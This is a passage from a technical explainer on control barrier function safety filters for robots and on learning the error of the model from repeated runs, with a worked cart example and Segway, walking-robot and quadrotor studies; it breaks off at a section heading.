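# Learning the Model Error in a Robot's Safety Constraint from Repeated Runs

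## The safety filter and what a wrong model does to it

A control barrier function is a tool from control theory for keeping a machine within limits its designers regard as safe, such as keeping a car a certain distance behind the one ahead or a balancing robot short of the angle at which it falls. Software built on such a function takes each command from the robot's ordinary controller and changes it only if it would carry the robot toward the limit too fast. The software predicts the effect of a command using equations of motion, which are never exact for a real robot. Masses are off by a few per cent, motors weaken as the battery drains, and friction is hard to model. In 2019 a group at the California Institute of Technology proposed running the robot, measuring the equations' error in the one quantity that decides safety, training a neural network to predict that error, adding the network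 to the software, and running the robot again. The group tried this on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, and later on a walking robot.

### Barrier functions

The theory covers robots whose motion has the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers such as positions, angles and speeds, and ẋ is its rate of change. The command u is a list of m numbers, such as motor voltages. The term f(x) is the motion with no command, and g(x) is the effect of each unit of command. Control theorists call such a system control-affine because the command appears only multiplied by g(x), never squared or inside another function.

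A designer describes safety with one function of the state, the barrier function h (in full, control barrier function, CBF). It is positive at safe states, zero on the edge and negative beyond. The safe set is

S = { x : h(x) ≥ 0 }

and a controller keeps the robot safe if S is forward invariant under it, which means that every motion starting in S stays in S. Whether this happens depends on the barrier rate, the time derivative of h along the robot's motion. By the chain rule it is

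ḣ(x, u) = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u)

where the gradient ∇h(x) lists the slopes of h in each direction of the state.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, an overview of the field, trace the basic result to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that S is invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every point of the edge (provided the gradient does not vanish there). A controller can do little with a rule that applies only at the edge, since by then it may be too late to brake gently. Some earlier work therefore demanded ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere in S. That is safe and much too strict: a car under such a rule could never get any closer to the car ahead, even from a kilometre away. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, replaced it with

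ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

In this condition, called the barrier condition, the decay function α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. As a result, h may fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly near it, and not at all on it. The most common choice is linear, α(h) = γh with γ > 0, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), a paper on combining controllers, also uses. The barrier condition then implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so if h starts positive, it can approach zero but never reach it.

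The condition also forces h to rise outside the safe set S, where h is negative and −α(h) is positive. Ames and colleagues note in their overview that noise or modelling error may push a real system out of S, and that a controller satisfying the condition drives it back.

A function h earns the name of control barrier function if at every state some available command satisfies the condition:

sup over u of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

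The method relies on a theorem that any sufficiently smooth (Lipschitz continuous) controller whose commands all satisfy the barrier condition makes S forward invariant. Conversely, if S is closed and bounded and some controller can keep the robot in it, then h satisfies the definition on S.

### The safety filter

Most robots already have a controller that does the job they are there for, and the designer wants to interfere with it as little as possible. Call its command v. At each state the safety filter solves a small optimisation problem:

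minimise ‖u − v‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The safety filter outputs the command nearest to v that satisfies the barrier condition. Because the system is control-affine, the condition is linear in u, so finding this command is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. A computer can solve it many times a second. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also uses the term "safety filter" for the resulting controller.

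With one constraint and no limits on the command, the program has a solution one can write down. Let p = ∇h(x)·f(x) be the part of the barrier rate that does not depend on the command and q = ∇h(x)·g(x) the part that multiplies it, a row of m numbers. The shortfall of the desired command is s = −α(h(x)) − p − q·v. If s is zero or negative, v already satisfies the condition and the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter returns

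u = v + s·q/‖q‖²

which is the smallest change that makes the condition hold with equality.

The construction divides by ‖q‖², so it can break down where q = 0. There the command has no immediate effect on h, and no choice of u helps, however strong the motors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters, states the requirement that q be nonzero as h having relative degree one. The relative degree is the number of times one must differentiate h along the motion before the command appears. A cart's distance to a wall has relative degree one if the command sets the cart's speed, and two if it sets the force, because force changes speed, which then changes position. Designers handle higher relative degrees with extended constructions (exponential and high-order barrier functions), or choose an h that already includes a speed.

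### A cart and a wall

A cart rolls along a line toward a wall at x = 1 m. Its state is its position x, and its command u is a speed in metres per second. The barrier function is the distance to the wall, h = 1 − x. The decay function is α(h) = 2h, and the desired speed is 1 m/s throughout. Under the nominal model, ẋ = u, the cart moves at exactly the commanded speed.

The gradient of h is −1, so the predicted barrier rate is −u and the barrier condition is −u ≥ −2(1 − x), or u ≤ 2(1 − x). The filter therefore passes on the smaller of 1 and 2(1 − x). The cart goes at full speed until it is half a metre from the wall, and then its speed falls in proportion to the distance left. If the model were exact, the distance would shrink as 0.5e^(−2t) from then on and the cart would never touch the wall.

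The real cart obeys ẋ = 1.2u + 0.1. Its motor delivers a fifth more speed than the command, and the floor slopes a little toward the wall. The filter, computed from the nominal model, issues the same commands as before. Starting from x = 0, the cart covers the first half metre at 1.3 m/s and reaches the wall after about 1.45 seconds, still moving at 10 cm/s. Suppose the wall is only a line on the floor. Beyond it h is negative and the filter commands reverse, and the cart settles where the two effects cancel:

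1.2 · 2(1 − x) + 0.1 = 0, so x ≈ 1.042

The robot comes to rest about 4.2 cm past the wall. There the command is 8.3 cm/s in reverse, the motor turns this into 10 cm/s, and the slope cancels all of it.

The effect of the error depends heavily on its sign. Under the same filter, a cart with a weak motor on a floor sloping the other way, say ẋ = 0.8u − 0.1, would stop about 6 cm short of the wall, which somewhat reduces performance but not safety.

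### The residual

Let f̂ and ĝ be the nominal model's versions of f and g. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, the paper that introduced the procedure, add and subtract the nominal terms in the barrier rate and get

ḣ(x, u) = ∇h(x)·(f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) + b(x) + a(x)·u

where

b(x) = ∇h(x)·(f(x) − f̂(x)) and a(x) = ∇h(x)·(g(x) − ĝ(x))

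The first term is the nominal barrier rate, which the filter can compute. The rest, b(x) + a(x)·u, is the residual, the true barrier rate minus the nominal one. The term b(x) is the error in drift, which is present even when the command is zero. A slope, a steady draught or a wrong estimate of gravity's pull on a leaning body all contribute to b. The numbers a(x), one for each command, are the error in actuator strength, as when a motor is stronger than specified or a body is heavier than its designer assumed.

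For the cart, the true barrier rate is −1.2u − 0.1 and the nominal one is −u, so a = −0.2 and b = −0.1. Both are negative because both errors make the cart approach the wall faster than the model predicts. The filter requires a barrier rate of at least −2h, but the true rate can be up to 0.3 lower than the rate it computes.

A robot with many states can have a wrong model in many directions, but the barrier condition contains only this one scalar error. An error in the equations of motion changes h only through its component along ∇h, and the rest moves the robot along a surface on which h is constant. Suppose the cart is on a wide floor with the same wall, and it also slides parallel to the wall at half a metre per second, which the model leaves out. The error in the equations of motion is now large, but the barrier rate is the same as before.

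Correcting a full model with n states and m commands means learning n(1 + m) unknown functions, n for the drift and nm for the commands, while the residual has only 1 + m. For a planar Segway with one motor command, Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, count a reduction from four functions to two, taking it as known that the rate of change of a position is a speed. But b and a still depend on the whole state, so the data must still cover the states that the robot visits. The sideways error can also matter later, because it carries the robot to other states, where b and a may have different values.

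The residual is linear in u only if the true robot is control-affine like its model, and b and a are fixed functions of the state only if the robot's behaviour does not change with time. The formula is therefore only approximate when there are gusts of wind or the battery drains during the run.

Once a particular controller u = k(x) is in charge, the command is itself a function of the state, and the residual collapses into a single number at each state:

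δ(x) = b(x) + a(x)·k(x)

Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020) call δ the projected disturbance in *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, because h projects the n-dimensional state onto a line and δ is the error in the speed of the point on that line. On the cart, δ is −0.3 while the filter lets the full 1 m/s through, −0.1 as the cart crosses the wall, and about −0.083 where it comes to rest. The filter keeps the nominal barrier rate at or above −α(h), so the true rate is at least −α(h) + δ. A negative δ can therefore carry the robot out of S, but only into an enlarged safe set. Results of this kind go back to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016). Because δ depends on both the robot and the controller, changing the filter changes δ at every state where the command changes.

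### The assumption that h is still valid

Correcting the barrier rate doesn't help if the real robot cannot satisfy the barrier condition. The 2019 barrier-function paper therefore assumes that if h is a valid barrier function for the nominal model, it is also valid for the real robot. This means that if some commands can keep the model inside a set, some commands can keep the robot inside it too. Taylor and colleagues explain that, technically, this assumption requires h to have the same relative degree for the robot as for the model, which follows if the robot has the same ability to act on its surroundings as the model.

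When commands have no limit, this requirement is easy to meet. As long as ∇h(x)·g(x) is not zero, a large enough command satisfies the condition whatever b is. The real cart responds to its command with a strength of 1.2, compared with 1 in the model, and any strength above zero would be enough. If the wheels lost all grip, the strength would be zero and the slope would carry the cart into the wall, however good the estimates of b and a were.

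The assumption is harder to satisfy when motors have limits, as real ones do. If the cart has no reverse gear, u cannot be negative. Under the nominal model, h is still a valid barrier function because u = 0 stops the cart. On the real floor, the cart keeps rolling toward the wall at 10 cm/s when u = 0, and from a few centimetres away no permitted command satisfies the condition. The motor is the same in both cases, so the drift alone makes h invalid. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that, even with an exact model, a safety filter may have no solution when the safety constraint conflicts with the actuators' limits. The theory of the learning method avoids this problem by letting u be any vector of real numbers, so on hardware someone has to check that the motors are strong enough.

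### Why learn the error

A designer who distrusts the model can instead plan for the worst. Suppose the cart's engineers are confident only that b lies within ±0.2 and a within ±0.4, twice the true errors. Guarding against every combination turns the barrier condition into

−u − 0.2 − 0.4|u| ≥ −2(1 − x)

The cart now begins to slow 80 cm from the wall instead of 50, and it stops 7.5 cm short. If the nominal model were perfect, it would stop 10 cm short. This hardly matters for a cart, but for a robot that has to place a foot on a narrow stone, a margin like that can make the task impossible. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues turn to learning because the worst-case approach can certify safety but may be overly conservative. Adaptive control, which adjusts a model's parameters while the robot runs, can handle large parameter errors, but only errors of restricted kinds. A neural network can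 in principle fit friction, flexing and anything else that depends on the state and the command, but it loses the worst-case filter's guarantee that the cart is safe whenever the assumed bounds are true.

The 2019 paper on episodic learning with control Lyapunov functions introduced the procedure as a method for stability. A control Lyapunov function V measures how far the robot is from its desired motion, and the controller must choose commands that make V shrink. A wrong model makes the predicted rate of change of V wrong by a drift term and a command term, as it does for h, and the procedure learns both terms from repeated runs. The test used a simulated Segway whose mass, inertia and motor parameters were altered at random by up to 10%. The controller computed from the unaltered model failed to follow a planned pitch trajectory. After 20 runs, the corrected controller followed it much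 better, and also better than the simple hand-made controller used at the start. Ten repetitions of the whole process gave similar results.

One difficulty from that work eases when one passes from V to h. Near the desired motion the gradient of V goes to zero, so the terms to be learned become tiny, small errors in them become large in proportion, and the optimisation behaves badly. Taylor and colleagues had to let the controller relax the stability condition there. A barrier function has, by definition, a gradient that does not vanish on the edge of the safe set, which is where accuracy matters most. (The command's effect on h, ∇h·g, can still vanish at particular states.)

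The companion paper *A Control Lyapunov Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection to State Stability* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2019) bounded the distance from the desired motion by the largest value of the projected error. The later safety result follows the same pattern. Future work listed on their conference poster about the same work, *A Control Lyapunov Function Approach to Episodic Learning*, included barrier functions and a test on physical hardware. The paper on barrier functions did both, running its test on a real Segway.

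## Running the robot and computing the labels

The cart's residual can be calculated from its true equation of motion. Nobody has that equation for a real robot, so engineers measure the residual instead. They run the robot, calculate from the logged data how fast h actually changed, and compare that with the barrier rate under the nominal model.

### One run

In the 2019 barrier-function paper, Taylor and colleagues draw each run's start state at random from a chosen set. For the simulated Segway, they varied the start state to imitate disturbances such as a push. The robot then moves for a fixed time under the current controller. The computer reads the state, solves the safety filter's small optimisation problem, sends the command to the motors and holds it constant until the next reading (sample-and-hold). Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues applied the procedure to a walking robot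 in *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (2021), running this loop 1,000 times a second. Each pass adds one state xᵢ and one command uᵢ to the log.

The rest happens after the run. A program evaluates h at every logged state, smooths the resulting series, differentiates it numerically and subtracts the nominal rate:

rᵢ = (hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ)/Δt − ∇h(xᵢ)·(f̂(xᵢ) + ĝ(xᵢ)uᵢ)

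Here Δt is the time between two readings, and rᵢ is the label, the number that the network will learn to predict. Taylor and colleagues keep the measured barrier rate as the label and add the nominal rate to the network's output, which is equivalent. We can calculate the label from the log, the formula for h and the nominal model without knowing what caused the error.

Suppose the cart is at x = 0.3 m, with a reading every 20 ms. The command is 1 m/s but the real cart moves at 1.3 m/s, so it covers 26 mm between readings and h falls from 0.700 to 0.674. The measured barrier rate is −1.3 m/s and the nominal rate is −1 m/s. The label is the measured rate minus the nominal rate, −0.3 m/s, which equals b + a·u for this cart.

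The difference has to span the interval in which the robot executed uᵢ. If the command drops from 1 to 0.5 m/s at some reading, a difference between the readings before and after it mixes the two commands and gives a barrier rate of −1.0 m/s. Subtracting the nominal rate for the new command, −0.5 m/s, then gives a label of −0.5 m/s, when the true residual is −0.2 m/s.

### Noise

Sensors add noise to the state and therefore to h, and differentiation magnifies it. Suppose the logged values of h have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 mm. Subtracting two values and dividing by Δt then gives a barrier rate whose error has a standard deviation of √2 mm/Δt. With readings 1 ms apart, as on the walking robot, this is about 1.4 m/s, more than four times the largest residual on the cart. Over 20 ms it is about 0.07 m/s, which is a quarter of the cart's residual at full speed but almost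 as large as the residual of 0.083 m/s where the cart comes to rest.

Smoothing also uses the intermediate readings. The slope of a straight line fitted to all 21 readings in a 20 ms window has an error of 0.036 m/s, half the error from using the two end readings alone. The network can also do the smoothing. The average of twenty consecutive 1 ms differences equals the 20 ms difference, because the intermediate readings cancel, so a network that gives nearly the same output at twenty neighbouring states does this averaging by itself. A very flexible network may fit the noise instead.

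The noise in h also depends on the state. In the first hardware test on the Segway, the barrier function was h = ½(1 − cθ̇²), where θ̇ is the pitch rate and c is a constant. An error in the measured pitch rate is multiplied by cθ̇ when it enters h, so the labels get noisier as the Segway pitches faster. The residual grows by the same factor, so the ratio of noise to signal doesn't change. But the filter has to absorb the absolute error, which is largest at the edge of the safe set, where the filter matters most.

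A longer window reduces accuracy in other ways. The difference over a window gives the average barrier rate, which is roughly the rate at the middle of the window. If the program assigns this rate to the end of a 20 ms window, the label is 10 ms late. As the cart begins to brake, its barrier rate changes by about 3 m/s every second, so the lag causes a label error of 0.03 m/s, a tenth of the residual. After a run, the program can assign the label to the middle of the window, but a system that learns while it drives has to wait for the later readings to do this.

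The blurring has no comparable fix. A 5 ms jerk of friction appears at a quarter of its height in a 20 ms difference. A 50 Hz vibration completes one full cycle in that window, so it disappears from the labels. Whether this matters depends on the robot. A slope or a wrong mass changes the barrier rate slowly, so its effect still appears in the labels when the window is long, but the effect of backlash in a gear may not.

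### When the command sets an acceleration

On a walking robot, the motors set torques, but a constraint on where the foot lands limits position. The barrier function h therefore has relative degree two, meaning that the command appears in ḧ but not in ḣ, so the filter can't use the condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) to choose a command.

Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues solve this with the exponential extension. They define a new function

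hₑ(x) = ḣ(x) + αₑh(x)

with a constant αₑ > 0. Whenever hₑ ≥ 0, we have ḣ ≥ −αₑh, which is the barrier condition with a linear decay function, so a robot that starts with h ≥ 0 and keeps hₑ ≥ 0 also keeps h ≥ 0. Because hₑ contains a speed, its derivative contains the command. The filter can therefore enforce the ordinary first-order condition on hₑ:

ḧ(x, u) + αₑḣ(x) ≥ −α(hₑ(x))

Suppose the cart's command is now an acceleration, v is its speed, and αₑ = 2. Then hₑ = 2(1 − x) − v, and hₑ ≥ 0 means v ≤ 2(1 − x). The first filter imposed this same speed limit, which is now the edge of a smaller safe set. A cart 30 cm from the wall at 1 m/s still has h = 0.3, but hₑ = −0.4, so the theory no longer guarantees that it will stop in time. Start states must therefore satisfy both h ≥ 0 and hₑ ≥ 0. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on drones that learn in flight, uses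 the general form, which repeats the step until the command appears: ψ₀ = h, then ψᵢ = ψ̇ᵢ₋₁ + αᵢ(ψᵢ₋₁). Every function before the last must stay at or above zero.

The walking robot has two barrier functions, one for each end of the interval in which the swinging foot must stay. The interval starts wide and shrinks to the width of the stepping stone by the end of the step. Each function has its own extension, residual and label.

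Since h depends on positions alone, the formula for ḣ contains no model error, provided the robot measures its joint speeds. All the error is in ḧ. The program computes hₑ from the log, differentiates it once and subtracts the nominal rate. If the robot measures only positions, the program has to differentiate twice, and the noise becomes much worse. For readings of h with 1 mm of noise, the standard deviations are:

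| Time between the readings used | Error in ḣ (one difference) | Error in ḧ (second difference) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 1.4 m/s | 2,400 m/s² |
| 5 ms | 0.28 m/s | 98 m/s² |
| 20 ms | 0.07 m/s | 6.1 m/s² |
| 100 ms | 0.014 m/s | 0.24 m/s² |

With samples 20 ms apart, the error in ḧ is more than half the acceleration of gravity. With samples 100 ms apart, the error is tolerable, but the second difference spans 200 ms, a large part of a step.

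### False labels

Random noise averages out over enough data. Some other errors don't, and the network learns them as if they were properties of the robot.

Foot strikes are the most obvious source of bad labels. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues model an impact as an instant jump in the state, with a formula that maps the state just before the strike to the state just after. If hₑ jumps by 0.5 m/s, a difference over 1 ms gives a rate of 500 m/s². A difference over 20 ms gives 25 m/s², but it spoils every label whose window contains the strike. The jump has nothing to do with b + a·u. The log shows when the foot reached the ground, so those windows can be removed and each step treated as a separate run. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues also trained with the mean absolute error because it is robust to outliers. Under a squared error, a label that is off by 100 pulls the fit a hundred times as hard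 as one that is off by 1, whereas under an absolute error both pull equally hard.

A delay between the command and the motor is harder to spot. Suppose the cart's motor responds 30 ms late. The labels are right at constant speed, but when the cart starts to brake, the log already contains the lower command while the wheels still execute the earlier, higher one. The label then comes out about 0.09 m/s too low, an error of nearly a third of the residual. The cart really is approaching the wall faster than its current command implies. But the difference depends on the command 30 ms earlier, so a function of the state can reproduce it only if the robot passes through that state in the same way each time. Shifting the command log by the measured delay gives clean labels for b and a, but the delay itself still has to be handled separately.

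Errors in the estimated state may not show up in the labels. Suppose the cart's position sensor always reads 2 cm too far from the wall. The differences between readings are unaffected, so every label is correct, but the cart is always 2 cm closer to the wall than h indicates. More runs won't reveal this, since the labels and the filter use the same sensor. Taylor and colleagues built input delay, sensor noise and state estimation into the simulator for their second Segway study, which makes it closer to the hardware than a simulator that reports its exact state.

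### Fitting the motion instead of its derivative

Pan and colleagues avoid differentiated labels in training. They add a network d̂_θ(x), with weights θ, to the nominal equations of motion, and integrate the sum forward from one measured state to the time of the next:

x̂_τ = x_tᵢ + ∫ from tᵢ to τ of ( f̂(x_w) + ĝ(x_w)u_w + d̂_θ(x_w) ) dw

This is a neural differential equation, a differential equation with a neural network on its right-hand side. Training adjusts θ to reduce the gap between predicted and measured states. Over m samples the loss is

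L(θ) = 1/(m−1) · Σᵢ ∫ from tᵢ to tᵢ₊₁ of δ_D(t_s − τ)‖x̂_τ − x_τ‖² dτ + λ‖θ‖²

δ_D is the Dirac delta function and is unrelated to the projected disturbance δ. It picks out the sampling times t_s, so each integral equals the squared prediction error at a measured state. The last term, scaled by λ, penalizes large network weights.

This removes the assumption that the barrier rate is constant between readings. It also handles irregular gaps, which are common on real computers, because the solver integrates over each gap's actual length. Shorter gaps automatically get less weight, which is appropriate because the same sensor noise causes a larger error in a rate computed over a shorter gap.

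Comparing each reading with a prediction doesn't remove the noise, because the prediction restarts at every measured state. Over 1 ms, the cart's residual of 0.3 m/s moves it by 0.3 mm, while two readings with 1 mm of noise differ by 1.4 mm through noise alone, which is the same ratio as before. To do better, the prediction would have to run across many readings before the comparison. This works like a longer window but lets the motion curve inside it.

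The method also has more to learn, because the network estimates the error in all n equations of motion, while the residual has only 1 + m functions. The network takes only the state as input, so it can represent the effect of the cart's overstrong motor only as far as the state determines the command. For a constraint on position, the filter also needs the derivative of the network with respect to the state. Pan and colleagues still use finite differences for their bound on the network's error. On a 38-gram quadrotor in the wind of three fans, these were so noisy that they smoothed them with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a state from noisy readings. Vamsi (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, fits a neural differential equation to the whole motion of a racing vehicle instead of the error of a nominal model, so the network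 must learn the known physics too.

### Risk in the first runs

The first runs use the uncorrected filter because there is no data yet to correct it. The procedure does not prevent the robot from breaking the constraint during these runs. In the Segway hardware test, all three data-collecting runs followed a speed profile that broke the constraint under the uncorrected filter. On the walking robot, during the same stage, the foot went as much as 9.2 cm past the edge of a stone specified as 8 cm wide.

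The test set-up therefore has to make a violation harmless. Engineers can draw the edge of the safe set well inside the point of real damage, and add a tether, a soft floor or an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the model. They can size the clear zone from rough bounds on the error. The cart's engineers trust their model to within ±0.2 in b and ±0.4 in a. In the worst case, the uncorrected filter lets the cart settle where 0.6 · 2(1 − x) + 0.2 = 0, about 17 cm past the line. The real cart stops 4.2 cm past the line, but the engineers don't know that before the first run, so the clear zone has to cover the full 17 cm.

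Pan and colleagues collect their first data under a worst-case filter instead. Over five flights in the fans' wind, it kept the quadrotor 27 cm from the forbidden zone on average, compared with 13 cm in still air, and the quadrotor was inside the zone 0.06% of the time. But a cautious filter gathers no data near the edge. The cart's worst-case filter stops it 7.5 cm short of the wall, so the log has no data from those last centimetres, where the network's estimate matters most. Pan and colleagues approach the edge in stages. They fly for 150 seconds under the worst-case filter, do a first round of training, and fly for another 150 seconds under the filter with the learned term. In the test flights, the filter from the first round kept the quadrotor 14 cm from the zone on average, and the quadrotor was inside the zone 0.41% of the time.

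## Choosing what the network learns

After a run, each log entry holds a state xᵢ, a command uᵢ and a label rᵢ, the measured residual. The engineers decide which function to fit to these entries. For the Segway, Taylor and colleagues trained one network for a(x) and another for b(x). For the walking robot, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues trained a network to predict the single number δ(x). In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2020) found a correction by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different outputs and moves toward those that earn a higher score. A designer can also learn the error in all the equations of motion and use it to compute the residual of any barrier function.

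For a robot with n states and m commands, the options are:

| Target | What the network fits | Functions to learn | Data it needs | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b separately | â(x)·u + b̂(x) ≈ r | 1 + m | Different commands at nearby states | Without that variety, the split between a and b is arbitrary |
| δ under the current controller | δ̂(x) ≈ r | 1 | Runs under the controller now in use | The estimate goes out of date when the controller changes |
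| Full state residual | d̂(x) + D̂(x)u ≈ ẋ − f̂(x) − ĝ(x)u | n(1 + m) | Rates of change of all states, and varied commands | Accuracy spent on errors that do not affect safety |
| Correction from reinforcement learning | â(x)·u + b̂(x), chosen for a high score | 1 + m | Many runs with added noise, by a robot that does not fall at once | Many more runs |

### Why one controller is not enough

For the Segway, Taylor and colleagues look for the pair of networks with the smallest average error over the N log entries:

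(1/N) Σᵢ |rᵢ − â(xᵢ)·uᵢ − b̂(xᵢ)|

Suppose every command in the log came from one state-feedback law, uᵢ = k(xᵢ). Take any function c(x) with one value per command, add c(x) to â(x) and subtract c(x)·k(x) from b̂(x). The new prediction at a logged entry is

(â(xᵢ) + c(xᵢ))·k(xᵢ) + b̂(xᵢ) − c(xᵢ)·k(xᵢ) = â(xᵢ)·k(xᵢ) + b̂(xᵢ)

The function c cancels, so every choice of c fits the data equally well. More runs under the same controller, better sensors or a larger network do not help, because this is true even with perfect labels at every state. But at any other command u, the old and new predictions differ by c(x)·(u − k(x)). This arbitrary difference matters because the purpose of learning is to change the command, and it matters more the further the new command is from the logged one.

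The cart has a = −0.2 and b = −0.1, and its log comes from the uncorrected filter, k(x) = min(1, 2(1 − x)). A network can match every label exactly with â = 0 and b̂(x) = −0.1 − 0.2k(x), which is the true answer with c = 0.2 added. At x = 0.3 the log contains only the command 1 m/s, and this network predicts a residual of −0.3 m/s there for any command. The true residual is −0.5 m/s if a new controller drives through that point at 2 m/s, and +0.1 m/s if it reverses at 1 m/s.

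The consequences depend on which of the perfect fits the training happens to find. With the estimates in the filter, the cart's barrier condition becomes −u + âu + b̂(x) ≥ −2(1 − x), and the cart behaves as follows:

| â | b̂(x) | Error on the log | The cart under the new filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (true) | −0.1 | 0 | Approaches the wall and never touches it |
| 0 | −0.1 − 0.2k(x) | 0 | Stops 1.0 cm short |
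| −0.6 | −0.1 + 0.4k(x) | 0 | Settles 1.2 cm past the wall |
| 1.5 | −0.1 − 1.7k(x) | 0 | Crosses the line at 1.3 m/s |

The fits with â = 0 and â = −0.6 are wrong but better than no correction, which left the cart 4.2 cm past the wall. In the last row, the estimate reverses the effect of the motor. The predicted barrier rate contains −u + 1.5u, so in the filter's constraint, driving forward increases the distance to the wall. The filter raises the command to as much as 1.6 m/s on the way and then lets the full desired speed through.

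In their earlier work with Lyapunov functions, Taylor and colleagues call the fitting problem underdetermined for this reason. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues add that this often produces models that have a low training loss but control the robot poorly.

The fit that training finds can depend on things unrelated to the robot, such as the units of the command. If a lookup table replaced the network, with its own â and b̂ for each state, both starting at zero, each step of gradient descent would change b̂ in proportion to 1 and â in proportion to u. The residual would therefore be split between b̂ and the product âu in the ratio 1 to u². For the cart at 1 m/s, each would take half, −0.15. If the engineers logged the same speed as 100 cm/s, almost all of the −0.3 would go to the command term. A real network shares information between states, so its split follows this ratio less closely, but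 the choice of units can still influence it.

### Varying the commands

Two different commands at the same state are enough to determine a and b. At x = 0.3 the cart's label is −0.3 for a command of 1 m/s and −0.26 for 0.8 m/s, so the slope is a = −0.2 and b = −0.1. When the command has m components, the log must contain m + 1 different commands near each state, and they must not all satisfy one common linear equation. Adaptive control has a related requirement called persistent excitation, which is that the data vary enough in every time window of some fixed length to determine all the unknowns.

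The simplest source of variety is random noise added to the command. In the simulated Segway study with Lyapunov functions, Taylor and colleagues added noise of up to ±20% of the command's size for the first ten runs, then reduced it linearly to zero over the next ten.

Noise of this size gives little information per sample. For a 1 mm error in h, the label over 20 ms has an error of about 0.07 m/s, and the difference between two such labels has an error of 0.1 m/s. Dividing by the 0.2 m/s between the two commands gives an error of 0.5 in a, which is two and a half times a. Reducing this to 0.05 takes about a hundred such pairs near the same state. Scaling the noise to the command also shrinks it where the command is small. The uncorrected filter commands zero as the cart crosses the wall, so noise set at 20% of the command is also zero there.

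It also matters where in the software the noise enters. Suppose the engineers perturb the desired command v and leave the filter to clean up the result, which seems the safe way to do it. Wherever the filter intervenes, its output satisfies the barrier condition with equality:

q(x)·u = −α(h(x)) − p(x)

where p and q are the nominal drift and command terms of the barrier rate. The right-hand side depends only on the state. So however v varies, all commands logged at that state satisfy one linear equation, and the log cannot determine the part of a along q. This is the direction in which the filter changes the command. On the cart, which has a single command, the noise vanishes completely: while the cart brakes, the filter turns desired speeds of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 m/s into the same 2(1 − x). The same holds for several different desired controllers behind one filter.

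Noise added after the filter does reach the motor, but some of it pushes the robot toward the edge of the safe set. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, point out that varying a robot's command in all directions might compromise its safety. They instead make sure that the data describe at least one safe direction well. Their estimator is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and here the uncertainty depends on the command as well as the state. When the uncertainty along the safe direction reaches a critical level, the controller applies a command in that direction and measures the response. In their simulated example, a car with adaptive cruise control tests how its brakes respond while it is still far from the car ahead. The cart could do the same by occasionally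 braking harder than the filter requires, say to 0.4 m/s where the limit is 0.6. This makes the run take longer but doesn't make it less safe, at least as long as the model has the sign of the motor's effect right.

Combining runs under several controllers also makes the data more varied, and the episodic procedure provides some of this variety without added noise. In the simulated Segway study with barrier functions, Taylor and colleagues ran ten experiments, each under a different blend of the original and corrected filters, and trained on all the data collected so far. But early blends are close to the original. At x = 0.5 m, the cart's uncorrected filter commands 1 m/s and the correct one 0.75 m/s, so a blend with a weight of 0.1 on the correction changes the command by only 0.025 m/s.

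The hardware test on the Segway had less variety because all three runs used the uncorrected filter and the same speed profile. The profile changed over time, so while the filter was idle, the command could differ between two visits to the same state. When the filter acted, the single motor command depended only on the state. Near the edge of the safe set, the networks could therefore separate a from b only by generalizing from other states.

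This carrying over is justified if a and b change little from one state to another. If the cart's engineers assume both are constant, the log of a single run is enough. The label is −0.3 at a command of 1 m/s and −0.1 at a command of zero, so a = −0.2 and b = −0.1. The assumption fails if the slope of the floor varies. *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty* (2020) makes a weaker assumption, a limit on how fast the unknown functions can change between states, and notes that tighter limits go with better performance.

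Adaptive control usually assumes that the unknown parameters are constant, and even then the robot's path may not provide enough information to identify them. In two simulated examples from *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026), the estimates converge to the true values on a curved path around an obstacle but not at nearly constant velocity, although the system stays safe throughout. The paper's safety proof does not require excitation, which only improves performance. A neural network fitted to logged data has no such proof, so if it splits the model error incorrectly, that mistake can lead directly to a wrong command.

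Engineers can check the data for variety before trusting a fit. *Learning Robust Safety Controllers for Uncertain Input-Affine Polynomial Systems* (2024) computes a barrier function and a controller directly from recorded data, and requires the data to pass a rank condition, which tests whether they vary in enough independent directions. No equally simple test exists for a general neural network, because the variety has to exist near each state. But engineers can look at the spread of logged commands among neighbouring states, and they can compare two networks trained from different random starting weights. If both networks predict the same labels but give different values of a, the data have not determined a.

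### One number for the walking robot

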